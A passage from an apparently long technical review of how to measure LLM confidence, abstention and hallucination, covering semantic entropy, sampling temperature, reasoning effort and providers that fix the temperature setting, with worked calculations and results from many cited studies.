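| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.057 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek's P(True) ranked answers much better than agreement did but had a worse Brier score. P(True) averaged 78% although 91% of the answers were right, and recalibration could reduce this underconfidence.

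Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same answers using two other wordings, and the stated confidence crossed a cut-off of 80% for between 4% and 9% of them. An evaluator should therefore fix the wording before choosing the cut-off.

These results rest on only nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. The answer key also needed correcting. Automatic matching had put DeepSeek's accuracy too low, at 86%, because it rejected correct variants such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". Grading errors like these make a model look more overconfident than it is.

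A larger comparison also favours stated confidence, but by less. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They measured stated confidence as the average across the samples that gave the most common answer, and agreement as the share of samples that gave that answer. The combined measure is the plain average of the two. The table shows AUROC.

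| Measure and number of samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence and agreement with two samples worked better than using either measure alone with eight. This is probably because they detect different errors, as their rankings of the answers were only weakly correlated when there were few samples. Agreement was sometimes the better measure. With eight samples, it scored higher than stated confidence on law questions (0.668 to 0.594) and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 to 0.817).

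Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the same kind of average. It raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926, but with so few errors, either change could be due to chance. The results from Del and colleagues are the better guide for an evaluator who can draw a second sample, although they come from mid-sized open models.

### How temperature changes disagreement

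Disagreement depends on the sampling temperature. At T = 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so entropy is 0 for almost every question and can't be used to rank them. At a very high temperature, the samples differ even when the model strongly favours one answer.

A small calculation shows both effects for a question with three possible replies, each starting with a different token. The tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the uncertain case, as in the earlier example, and 6, 1 and 0 in the confident case. The table gives the entropy that the temperature formula implies.

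| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Confident (6, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Of these settings, T = 1 separates the two cases best, but the best temperature would be different with other scores. A cut-off chosen at one temperature is wrong at another, because an entropy of 0.44 indicates the uncertain case at T = 0.5 and the confident case at T = 2.

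In some experiments, intermediate temperatures worked best. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) applies semantic entropy to the commands that models send to other software. Compared with T = 1, sampling at T = 0.5 lowered average AUROC by up to 0.09, and T = 1.5 raised it by up to 0.04, but temperatures above 1.5 undid the gain. For questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0 gave the best results, and that most of the benefit of extra samples came within the first 15 to 20.

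Pawar and colleagues found no such regularity when they varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced more varied answers but did not consistently improve error detection. They report the clearest contrast for a classifier that combines semantic entropy or a related measure with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, its AUROC rose from 0.634 at T = 0.5 to 0.706 at T = 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461, which is worse than chance.

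Ambiguity may explain part of the difference. One AmbigQA question asks how many people sit on a criminal jury, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, so varied answers needn't be errors. Each set had only about 200 questions, and the classifier had learned from graded examples, so these figures are not a clean test of semantic entropy alone.

Measures that use the token probabilities of a single reply can be less sensitive to temperature. In *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), the best such measures had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84 on 500 mathematics problems at every temperature tested from 0.3 to 1.0. That test used one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini.

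### Errors that every sample repeats

Disagreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In the comparison by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A right answer can at best tie with an error repeated in every sample. For DeepSeek, this limits the AUROC of agreement to 5/9 + ½ × 4/9, or 0.78. The measured value of 0.765 was close to that limit.

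Repeated errors also weaken semantic entropy on larger models. Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions, with at least ten samples per question. The AUROC of standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62. On the set drawn from AA-Omniscience's finance and law questions, it was 0.51, barely better than chance. Depending on the set, all samples fell into a single group on 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, which made the entropy 0.

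Some of that apparent agreement may come from the grouping. A variant that measures how similar the replies are, without sorting them into groups, scored 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the standard method. The variant did much worse with GPT-4.1-mini, scoring 0.47 and 0.58, so it isn't a reliable fix.

A model can even be consistently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first looked for facts that small open models gave correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at T = 0.5. They then added ordinary instructions to the prompt, such as a request to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

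Under the changed prompts, the models made errors on 3% to 14% of the facts they knew. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy at T = 1, and classed 9% to 43% of these errors as high-certainty. These shares exclude errors on facts the models did not know. Sampling at T = 0.5 for semantic entropy gave similar results.

Rewording the question can expose some of these errors, because a different prompt may produce the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For more than 60% of the questions that the models had originally got wrong, at least one of ten paraphrases produced the right answer. The models answered another 36% wrongly in every version, without expressing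 any uncertainty.

Adding an instruction that permitted "I don't know" reduced that 36% to 4%, because the models then expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining confident errors, though this varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest average scores to questions on which the models expressed uncertainty in some version of the prompt. The errors they detected best were therefore often ones that permitting "I don't know" might have prevented.

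## Setting the temperature

Temperature affects both what a model replies and how much its replies disagree. The same question can get "I don't know" at one temperature and a confident date at another. If a model chose between complete replies in one step, an evaluator could calculate the size and direction of the change from the temperature formula. Most models write many tokens before they reach an answer, so the evaluator also needs to count abstentions experimentally at several temperatures.

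### A single choice between replies

Let q_j be the probability of reply j at T = 1, and let b = 1/T. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power b and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If "don't know" is reply a, its probability is

p_a = q_a^b / Σ_j q_j^b

Taking natural logarithms gives ln p_a = b ln q_a − ln Σ_j q_j^b, and the slope with respect to b is

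d(ln p_a)/db = ln q_a − Σ_j p_j ln q_j

The last term is the average log-probability of all the replies, weighted by how likely each one is at the current temperature. Lowering the temperature raises b, so abstention becomes more common if the log-probability of "don't know" is above this average and less common if it is below.

The most likely reply is always above the average, so if it is "don't know", raising the temperature always reduces abstention. If "don't know" is the least likely reply, raising the temperature always increases abstention. Otherwise, abstention can rise to a peak and then fall, because the average drops as unlikely replies gain weight.

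Two invented cases for the question about Mohammed Racim's date of birth show the difference. In case 1, the model has no information about the date. At T = 1, "don't know" has a probability of 0.30 and seven wrong dates have 0.10 each. In case 2, also at T = 1, "don't know" has a probability of 0.20, the right date has 0.40, and four wrong dates have 0.10 each.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
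|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, don't know | 100% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Case 1, wrong | 0% | 44% | 70% | 80% |
| Case 2, don't know | 0% | 17% | 20% | 19% |
| Case 2, right | 100% | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| Case 2, wrong | 0% | 17% | 40% | 54% |

At T = 0.5, b is 2, so the probabilities are squared before rescaling. In case 1, "don't know" gets 0.09 and the seven wrong dates get 0.01 each, so the abstention rate is 0.09/0.16, or 56%. The slope at T = 1 is ln 0.30 minus the average log-probability of −1.97, or 0.77. Raising b by 0.1, which lowers T to 0.91, increases abstention by about 8%, from 30% to 32%. In case 2, the log-probability of "don't know" equals the average at T = 1, so the slope is zero and abstention is at its peak.

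Case 2 also shows why the abstention rate alone isn't enough. Between T = 0.5 and T = 2, abstention rises by only 2 points, but wrong answers more than triple. With an error penalty of 1, the score falls from 50 to −27 points per 100 questions.

A real test mixes both kinds of question. If half the questions were like case 1 and half like case 2, abstention would fall from 50% at T = 0 to 25% at T = 1. With a different mix it could rise, so we can't predict from the formula alone whether abstention will rise or fall on a whole test.

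### Replies that begin with reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the temperature applies to every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. Several lines of reasoning can end in the same reply, and the temperature acts on each line separately.

Suppose a model answers "don't know" 60% of the time at T = 1. It reaches that answer by three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.20, and reaches a date by a single line with probability 0.40. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it picks a line in one step. The table compares this model with one that chooses directly between "don't know" (0.60) and the date (0.40).

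| Abstention rate | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Three lines lead to "don't know" | 0% | 43% | 60% | 68% |

The two models behave identically at T = 1, but raising the temperature makes one abstain less and the other abstain more. Greedy decoding produces the date, although most continuations lead to "don't know". The same can happen when the probability of abstaining is split among different wordings, such as "I don't know", "Unknown" and "I'm not sure". A prompt that prescribes one phrase for abstaining reduces this problem.

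By the time the model has finished reasoning, its final choice may be almost certain. With only one alternative answer, if the reasoning makes "Unknown" 99% likely at T = 1, it is still 91% likely at T = 2. Temperature then affects abstention mainly by changing the reasoning.

Raising the temperature also doesn't necessarily even out a model's final answers. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to produce random values from a stated distribution, such as a uniform one. The values still failed statistical tests at temperatures as high as 10. The researchers varied one setting at a time and left the others at their recommended values, so top-k and top-p may have limited the effect.

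Long replies are also more likely to contain a stray token that ruins the text. If each token has a 1% chance of being one, 95% of 300-token replies will contain at least one. If the chance is 0.01%, only 3% will. A temperature that works for one-word answers may therefore be too high for replies that contain reasoning.

### Abstention from T = 0 to T = 2

Ling and colleagues measured abstention on their true-or-false problems at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. In the prompt, they offered "Unknown" as an option and asked for step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. They tested only Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, because the services running their other models didn't apply the temperature setting.

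The largest rise in abstention between T = 0 and T = 2 was 7.4 percentage points, for Olmo on FOLIO (the problems in everyday language). Gemini's abstention rose by 5.2 points on FLD (the synthetic problems). With 500 problems in each set, these are net increases of 37 and 26 abstentions. The other two combinations of model and problem set showed no significant change.

A test across all six temperatures found no significant effect in any of the four combinations. The two increases appeared only when Ling and colleagues compared each problem's reply at T = 0 with its reply at T = 2. Pairing replies by problem makes a test more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

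Even the larger increase is about a fifth of the 34.5% average abstention rate that the "Unknown" option produced. Ling and colleagues conclude that adjusting the temperature can't remove the effect of the option. This is fair for these two models, but the net change can be small even when many problems switch to abstention and many others switch away from it. The sweep tracked only abstention, so it doesn't show whether the remaining answers became less accurate.

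*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tests whether reasoning models ask for missing information instead of answering incomplete mathematics problems. It compared one reply at T = 0 with five replies at T = 0.6, using 50 problems of each type from each source, and also found that the rate of asking for information changed only slightly. The temperature range is narrow, but the comparison extends the result to questions that a model shouldn't answer.

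### When high temperatures break the output

Ling and colleagues had to restrict Olmo to the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Without this top-k setting, none of its replies at T = 2 contained a "Final answer" line. Counting every missing answer as an abstention would have given an abstention rate of 100%, even though the model had stopped producing usable text.

Broken replies therefore need their own category. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) separates replies in the exact format required, replies in a looser format, and replies from which no answer could be read. It also records which replies reached the length limit. In its temperature sweep, Llama-3.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, was 44.7 points lower at T = 1.3 than at T = 0.7. The paper separately reports accuracy among correctly formatted replies, which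 helps distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones.

Top-k and top-p can prevent such failures, but they also change what a temperature test measures. Some open models come with default values for both. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, turned off these defaults for the open models and sampled from all tokens. For Gemini Flash-Lite, it set top-p to 1 but kept the default top-k. Ling and colleagues also set top-p to 1 for their Gemini model. If the model's default top-k remained active, their result at T = 2 applies only to sampling from a limited set of tokens.

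The order in which software applies temperature and top-p also affects the probabilities. In the earlier example, the tokens "June", "I" and "March" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 2 and top-p is 0.9. Software that applies the temperature first keeps all three tokens, and "I" has a probability of 31%. Software that applies top-p first removes "March", and "I" has a probability of 38%.

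The effect on real tests is usually modest. At the lower temperatures in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, applying top-p first raised one model's accuracy by 12 points over sampling without truncation. This was the largest difference in 72 comparisons, so luck probably contributed. The other 71 differences were no larger than 8 points.

Higher temperatures can also change the wording of a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled replies from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the share of replies that opened with a standard refusal fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the total share of refusals fell only from about 96% to 93%, judging by the published percentages. A grader that recognised only the standard openings would have greatly overstated the drop in refusals. The paper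 covers safety refusals, but the same problem could affect a grader that looks for set phrases in "don't know" replies.

### Fabrication in document questions

Roig tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. The documents contained about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, although only some of the models could handle the longer ones. Roig measured fabrication rates on the questions about people, things or details missing from the documents.

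Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, based on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at a temperature above 0 in 48 of them (53%) and at T = 0 in the other 42.

That comparison pools three settings against one. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally likely to come first, a higher temperature would win in about 68 of the 90 combinations (75%) and T = 0 in 22 or 23. T = 0 won in 42, and the other three averaged 16 wins each, so the count favours T = 0 on this baseline.

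The 75% baseline is also doubtful because it assumes that the four averages are equally noisy. Eight runs at T = 0 largely repeat one another, so their average is nearly as noisy as a single run. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) notes that hosted models can vary even at T = 0, so the runs may not be identical. At higher temperatures, the runs differ more, and averaging removes more of the noise. A noisier average is more likely to rank first or last by chance. In the extreme case, T = 0 would rank first half the time with no real effect, so its 47% doesn't show that it reduces fabrication.

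Ties could also distort the count, and Roig states no rule for them. DeepSeek V3.1 had the same fabrication rate, 14.38%, at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.7 on one type of hardware. Roig suspects that this came from the software running the model, because on other hardware the model's fabrication rate rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43%. If every tie counted as a win for T = 0, about 20 ties would be needed to explain its surplus of wins, and that many exact ties are unlikely between averages of eight runs.

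The size of the differences matters more than the number of wins. For each model, Roig reports the fabrication rate at the settings that gave the best overall accuracy, and the lowest fabrication rate at any temperature on any hardware. With the shortest documents, the median gap between these two rates is 0.2 percentage points across the 35 models. The gap is zero for 14 models and reaches its maximum of 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

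This gap shows that an evaluator who had already chosen a temperature for accuracy could gain little by choosing again for low fabrication. Even the small gains are partly luck, because they come from picking the lowest of several noisy results. For example, two servers with the same hardware gave fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% for Qwen3 235B at T = 0. The gap doesn't measure the difference between T = 0 and T = 1, because the most accurate setting varied between models.

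The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. With short documents, the models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. To test temperature directly, researchers would ask every model the same questions at two fixed temperatures and report how much each model's fabrication rate rose or fell.

### Endless loops at low temperatures

Roig found a clearer effect on endless loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The table gives the share of replies that reached the limit for some of the worst-affected models.

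| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
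| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |

Once repeated text becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding makes no random choice that could break the loop. With sampling, an unlikely token can end it. The rate fell with each increase in temperature in eight of the ten cases Roig lists, and in the other two it was lower at T = 1 than at T = 0.

The ratios can exaggerate the practical effect. GLM 4.7 looped about 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1, but the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. With documents of 32,000 tokens, most models rarely looped at any temperature, so the problem is small for tests with short questions.

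*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that low temperatures make models that write long reasoning more likely to repeat themselves, and that developers usually recommend settings between 0.6 and 1 for these models.

A looping reply is neither an abstention nor an attempt. Counting it as an abstention would make the model look more cautious at T = 0, and counting it as a wrong answer would make it look less accurate. Moon found an extreme case of the first problem in a partly trained version of SmolLM3, which hit the length limit on 99% of its replies. The grader classed most of its replies as abstentions, and the model scored 16 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 3. The version from the next stage of training scored −108.

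### Changes in right and wrong answers

Moon used greedy decoding for his main results and then checked four small open models with sampling at T = 1. The prompt stated a threshold of 75%, which corresponds to a penalty of 3. Each model answered 100 short factual questions once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the abstention rates and scores. The greedy result is before the arrow, and the sampled average is after it.

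| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Same decision in all five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 16 → 15.4 | 15 → 18.4 | 69 → 66.2 | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53 → 44.0 | 43 → 51.2 | 4 → 4.8 | 82% |
| Tulu 3 | 59 → 54.6 | 38 → 37.8 | 3 → 7.6 | 79% |
| SmolLM3 | 53 → 39.6 | 35 → 44.6 | 12 → 15.8 | 67% |

Abstention changed by −2.8 to +4.6 points, and only Tulu 3's increase was clearly larger than chance. The scores changed more. OLMo 2's score fell from −76 to −110 and SmolLM3's from −52 to −94, mostly because sampling replaced right answers with wrong ones, as in case 2 above. Tulu 3's extra abstentions replaced right answers, and its number of errors stayed almost the same.

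A model's abstention rate can stay nearly the same even when its decisions on individual questions vary between samples. OLMo 3's rate fell by less than 3 points, but on 55 of the 100 questions its five samples included both attempts and abstentions. An evaluator who needs to know which questions a model declines can't rely on a single sampled run.

Early research on temperature mostly measured accuracy. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts at each. No model's accuracy changed significantly between T = 0 and T = 1. GPT-3.5, the only model they tested at higher settings, produced incoherent text by T = 1.6. Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

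We can learn little about abstention from this result, because accuracy stays the same when wrong answers replace abstentions. Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. In a larger test of GPT-3.5, Renze and Guven found that temperature changed the results on individual problems in two of the ten question sets, although the average for each set stayed similar.

Small models are often more sensitive to temperature than large ones. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. The largest relative variation in instruction-following performance across temperatures was 155% for models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and 22% for models of 40 to 80 billion. They didn't count abstentions, but "reply 'I don't know' if you are unsure" is also an instruction, so a high temperature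 might disrupt abstention more in a small model.

The choice of questions can predetermine part of the result. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) raised the temperature only on questions that each model had answered correctly at T = 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The test also left out every question that the model declined at T = 0, so it can't show whether a higher temperature turns abstentions into answers. A sweep meant to measure abstention should include all the questions, whatever the model replied at T = 0.

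Changing the temperature is also a poor way to correct confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to questions that models had answered confidently but wrongly. At T = 0.7, a Mistral model repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of samples and a Qwen model in 72%. The right answer appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At T = 1, the models repeated the errors less often, but the text became incoherent instead of more accurate.

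Kabakuş (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination*, compared the effects of temperature and prompting on Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The models were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The prompts contained no examples, a few worked examples, or an instruction to say "I don't know". The choice of prompt had a significant effect on all three models, and temperature had a comparatively minor one.

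Kabakuş measured how closely each reply matched a reference answer, using exact matches, shared words and similarity of meaning. These measures don't count abstentions, and a wrong answer can score higher than a sensible "I don't know" because it shares more words with the reference. The study supports the claim that prompts affect the text more than temperature does, but it doesn't show how either affects the balance between errors and abstentions.

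### Choosing a setting

To predict how a model will behave in use, the evaluator should copy the application's settings, including top-k, top-p and the length limit. If users will get replies sampled at T = 0.7, a test at T = 0 can overstate or understate how often the model abstains. In case 1 above, greedy decoding abstains every time, while a user at T = 1 gets a fabricated date 70% of the time. Each user usually sees one sampled reply, so the relevant result is the average over many samples, not the result for the model's most likely reply.

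A public leaderboard has no single application whose temperature it can copy. Using the same temperature for every model may not be fair, because the same value can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. Moon calculated the temperature that would best fit each model's multiple-choice probabilities to its results. For OLMo 3, it was 2.19 after training on example responses and 3.57 after further training on preferences between responses. If the second stage had only multiplied the model's scores by a constant, T = 1 in the later version would correspond to about T = 0.6 in the earlier one. The developer's recommended settings are a reasonable default for a leaderboard because many applications will use them, but the publisher should list them beside each score.

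To test whether a conclusion depends on temperature, the evaluator should run several temperatures, such as T = 0, T = 1 and the setting used in practice. The questions, prompt, grader and other sampling settings should stay the same, and each temperature above 0 needs several runs. Comparing the replies to each question across temperatures shows how many changed between right, wrong, abstained and broken. If the ranking of two models changes with temperature at the chosen error penalty, the evaluator should report the result for each temperature instead of calling one model better.

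Reporting only the best temperature for each model inflates the score, because the best of several results is partly due to chance. A developer can tune the temperature on one set of questions and report the score on another. Detectors that rely on disagreement between sampled answers need separate samples at a temperature above 0, regardless of the temperature used for the graded reply.

The prompt usually deserves attention before the temperature. In the PopQA experiment described earlier, adding one sentence that permitted "I don't know" changed GPT-5 mini's abstention rate far more than temperature changed any rate in the sweep by Ling and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and questions, but an evaluator with time for only a few extra runs will probably learn more from testing a second prompt than a third temperature.

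## Reasoning effort, and models whose temperature is fixed

An evaluator can compare temperatures only on a model that accepts the setting, and several leading commercial models of late 2026 don't. If a request includes a temperature, the provider may apply it, reject the request with an error, or ignore the value and reply as usual.

### Which models accept a temperature

| Model and service | Temperature | Reasoning before the reply |
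|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI | Not supported | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | Only with reasoning off | Optional |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | Leave unset; some values cause an error | Always on |
| Claude Fable 5, Amazon Bedrock | 1.0 or unset | Always on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter | Ignored without an error | Optional |

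The first two rows come from OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. An evaluator can vary the temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra by switching its reasoning off, but the results then describe the model without reasoning. Most users get the default medium reasoning effort and may see a different abstention rate.

OpenAI's restriction also covers token probabilities, so when reasoning is on, an evaluator can't calculate P(True) and has to use the model's stated confidence or the disagreement between samples.

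Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an earlier version on Amazon's Bedrock service, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and requires a top-p of at least 0.99. Replies at that temperature still vary from run to run, and evaluators can't compare them with greedy decoding.

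Failures that return no error are the most likely to mislead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, a request that sets the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds, but the setting has no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator could test such a model at a range of temperature settings, see no change in how often it abstains, and wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect abstention.

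Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite responded to temperature when Ling and colleagues tested it, although newer Gemini models may differ. Evaluators who run an open model on their own hardware can choose any temperature because they control the sampling software.

### Checking whether the setting works

A question with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a town in France. Reply with the name only", gives a quick test:

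1. Ask it 20 times at T = 0, each time in a new conversation.
2. Ask it 20 more times at the highest temperature the service accepts, and keep everything else the same.
3. Count the different answers in each batch.

If the setting works, the first batch should be almost uniform and the second much more varied. Similar variety in both batches suggests that the service ignores the setting.

The test needs a question on which the model's answers vary. Suppose the service ignores the temperature setting and the most likely town has a probability of 40%. The chance of getting that town 20 times in a row is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, so 20 identical answers in the first batch would be strong evidence that the setting works. If the town had a probability of 99%, 20 identical answers would occur 82% of the time even with the setting ignored, so they would be weak evidence.

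Garbled text in the second batch also suggests that the setting works. A third batch at T = 1 can show whether the service limits high values. If it does, the batches at T = 1 and T = 2 would look alike.

### Why more reasoning can raise or lower abstention

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that influences how much reasoning text a model writes before it replies. Users can often change it even when temperature is fixed. Some developers offer named levels, such as low, medium and high, and others offer a token budget.

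More reasoning can reveal that a model is uncertain. Asked for Mohammed Racim's date of birth, a model might first generate "March 3, 1901", then generate a different year, and answer "I don't know" because the two years conflict. More reasoning can also make a guess look better supported than it is. Once "1901" is in the reasoning, the model may add invented details that fit it.

The effect of more reasoning on errors depends on coverage and on accuracy among attempts. If a model attempts a share c of the questions and gets a share e of those wrong, it answers c × e of all questions wrongly. Suppose a model attempts 50% of the questions and gets 60% of those wrong, so its wrong answers make up 30% of the test. If more reasoning raises coverage to 60%, the error rate among attempts has to fall to 50% to keep wrong answers at 30%.

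### Reasoning length on factual questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, which answered SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions without search access. The prompt asked most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". That wording made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstain on more than 80% of the questions, so those two got a prompt without the instruction.

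For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently with reasoning effort. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. The number of wrong answers changed much more. The table shows the change on SimpleQA, in percentage points of all questions, from the least reasoning to the most.

| Model | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|
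| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Zhao and colleagues use "hallucination ratio" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience differs because it leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

To explain the changes, they looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at only one of the two reasoning levels. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini answered wrongly only at lower effort, it abstained on 93.1% at higher effort and answered the rest correctly. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly only at higher effort, it had abstained on 95.0% at lower effort.

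These percentages probably make the switches from abstaining to answering wrongly look more significant than they are. A small model like gpt-oss-20b knows few of the answers on SimpleQA, so it probably abstained on most of the questions it didn't get wrong at low effort, and new errors had to come mainly from those. Some replies would also have changed between two runs at the same effort. But neither point can explain the 25-point rise in errors. Accuracy showed no consistent trend, so most of the extra errors must have replaced abstentions.

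Plain accuracy would barely register this change, whereas an error penalty of 1 would lower gpt-oss-20b's score by about 25 points per 100 questions.

Zhao and colleagues found signs of *confirmation bias*, in which the model's reasoning supports its first guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005" and ended with the wrong answer, "I am fairly sure it's 2005". They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort.

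The second finding is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it seems. Reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long, so a wrong answer 17% of the way through it came after about three times as many tokens as one 46% of the way through the shorter reasoning. The better evidence is that wrong answers kept recurring in the longer reasoning, often with made-up details.

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. Nobody can work out a fact like a stranger's birthday from general patterns, and extra reasoning can't add information about that fact because it only reprocesses what a fixed model already contains. This limits accuracy, but a model that reasons briefly may still fall below the limit. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often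 couldn't finish reasoning in 256.

Newer models may not follow the 2025 pattern. In the AA-Omniscience results given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly more accurate at maximum effort than at high effort, with almost no change in wrong answers. That comparison leaves out the lower effort levels, where the change could be larger.

### Reasoning about questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, whereas AbstentionBench also includes questions on which a model should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 16, and added four sets of mathematics and science problems. They focused on recall (how often a model abstains when it should) because the models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

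Recall varied widely across the 20 models and 20 datasets. It was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from (DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B). Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail and then solved the problem.

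They also stopped s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable problems, but recall stayed the same on one set of incomplete problems and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so the trend may not hold for models that end their own reasoning.

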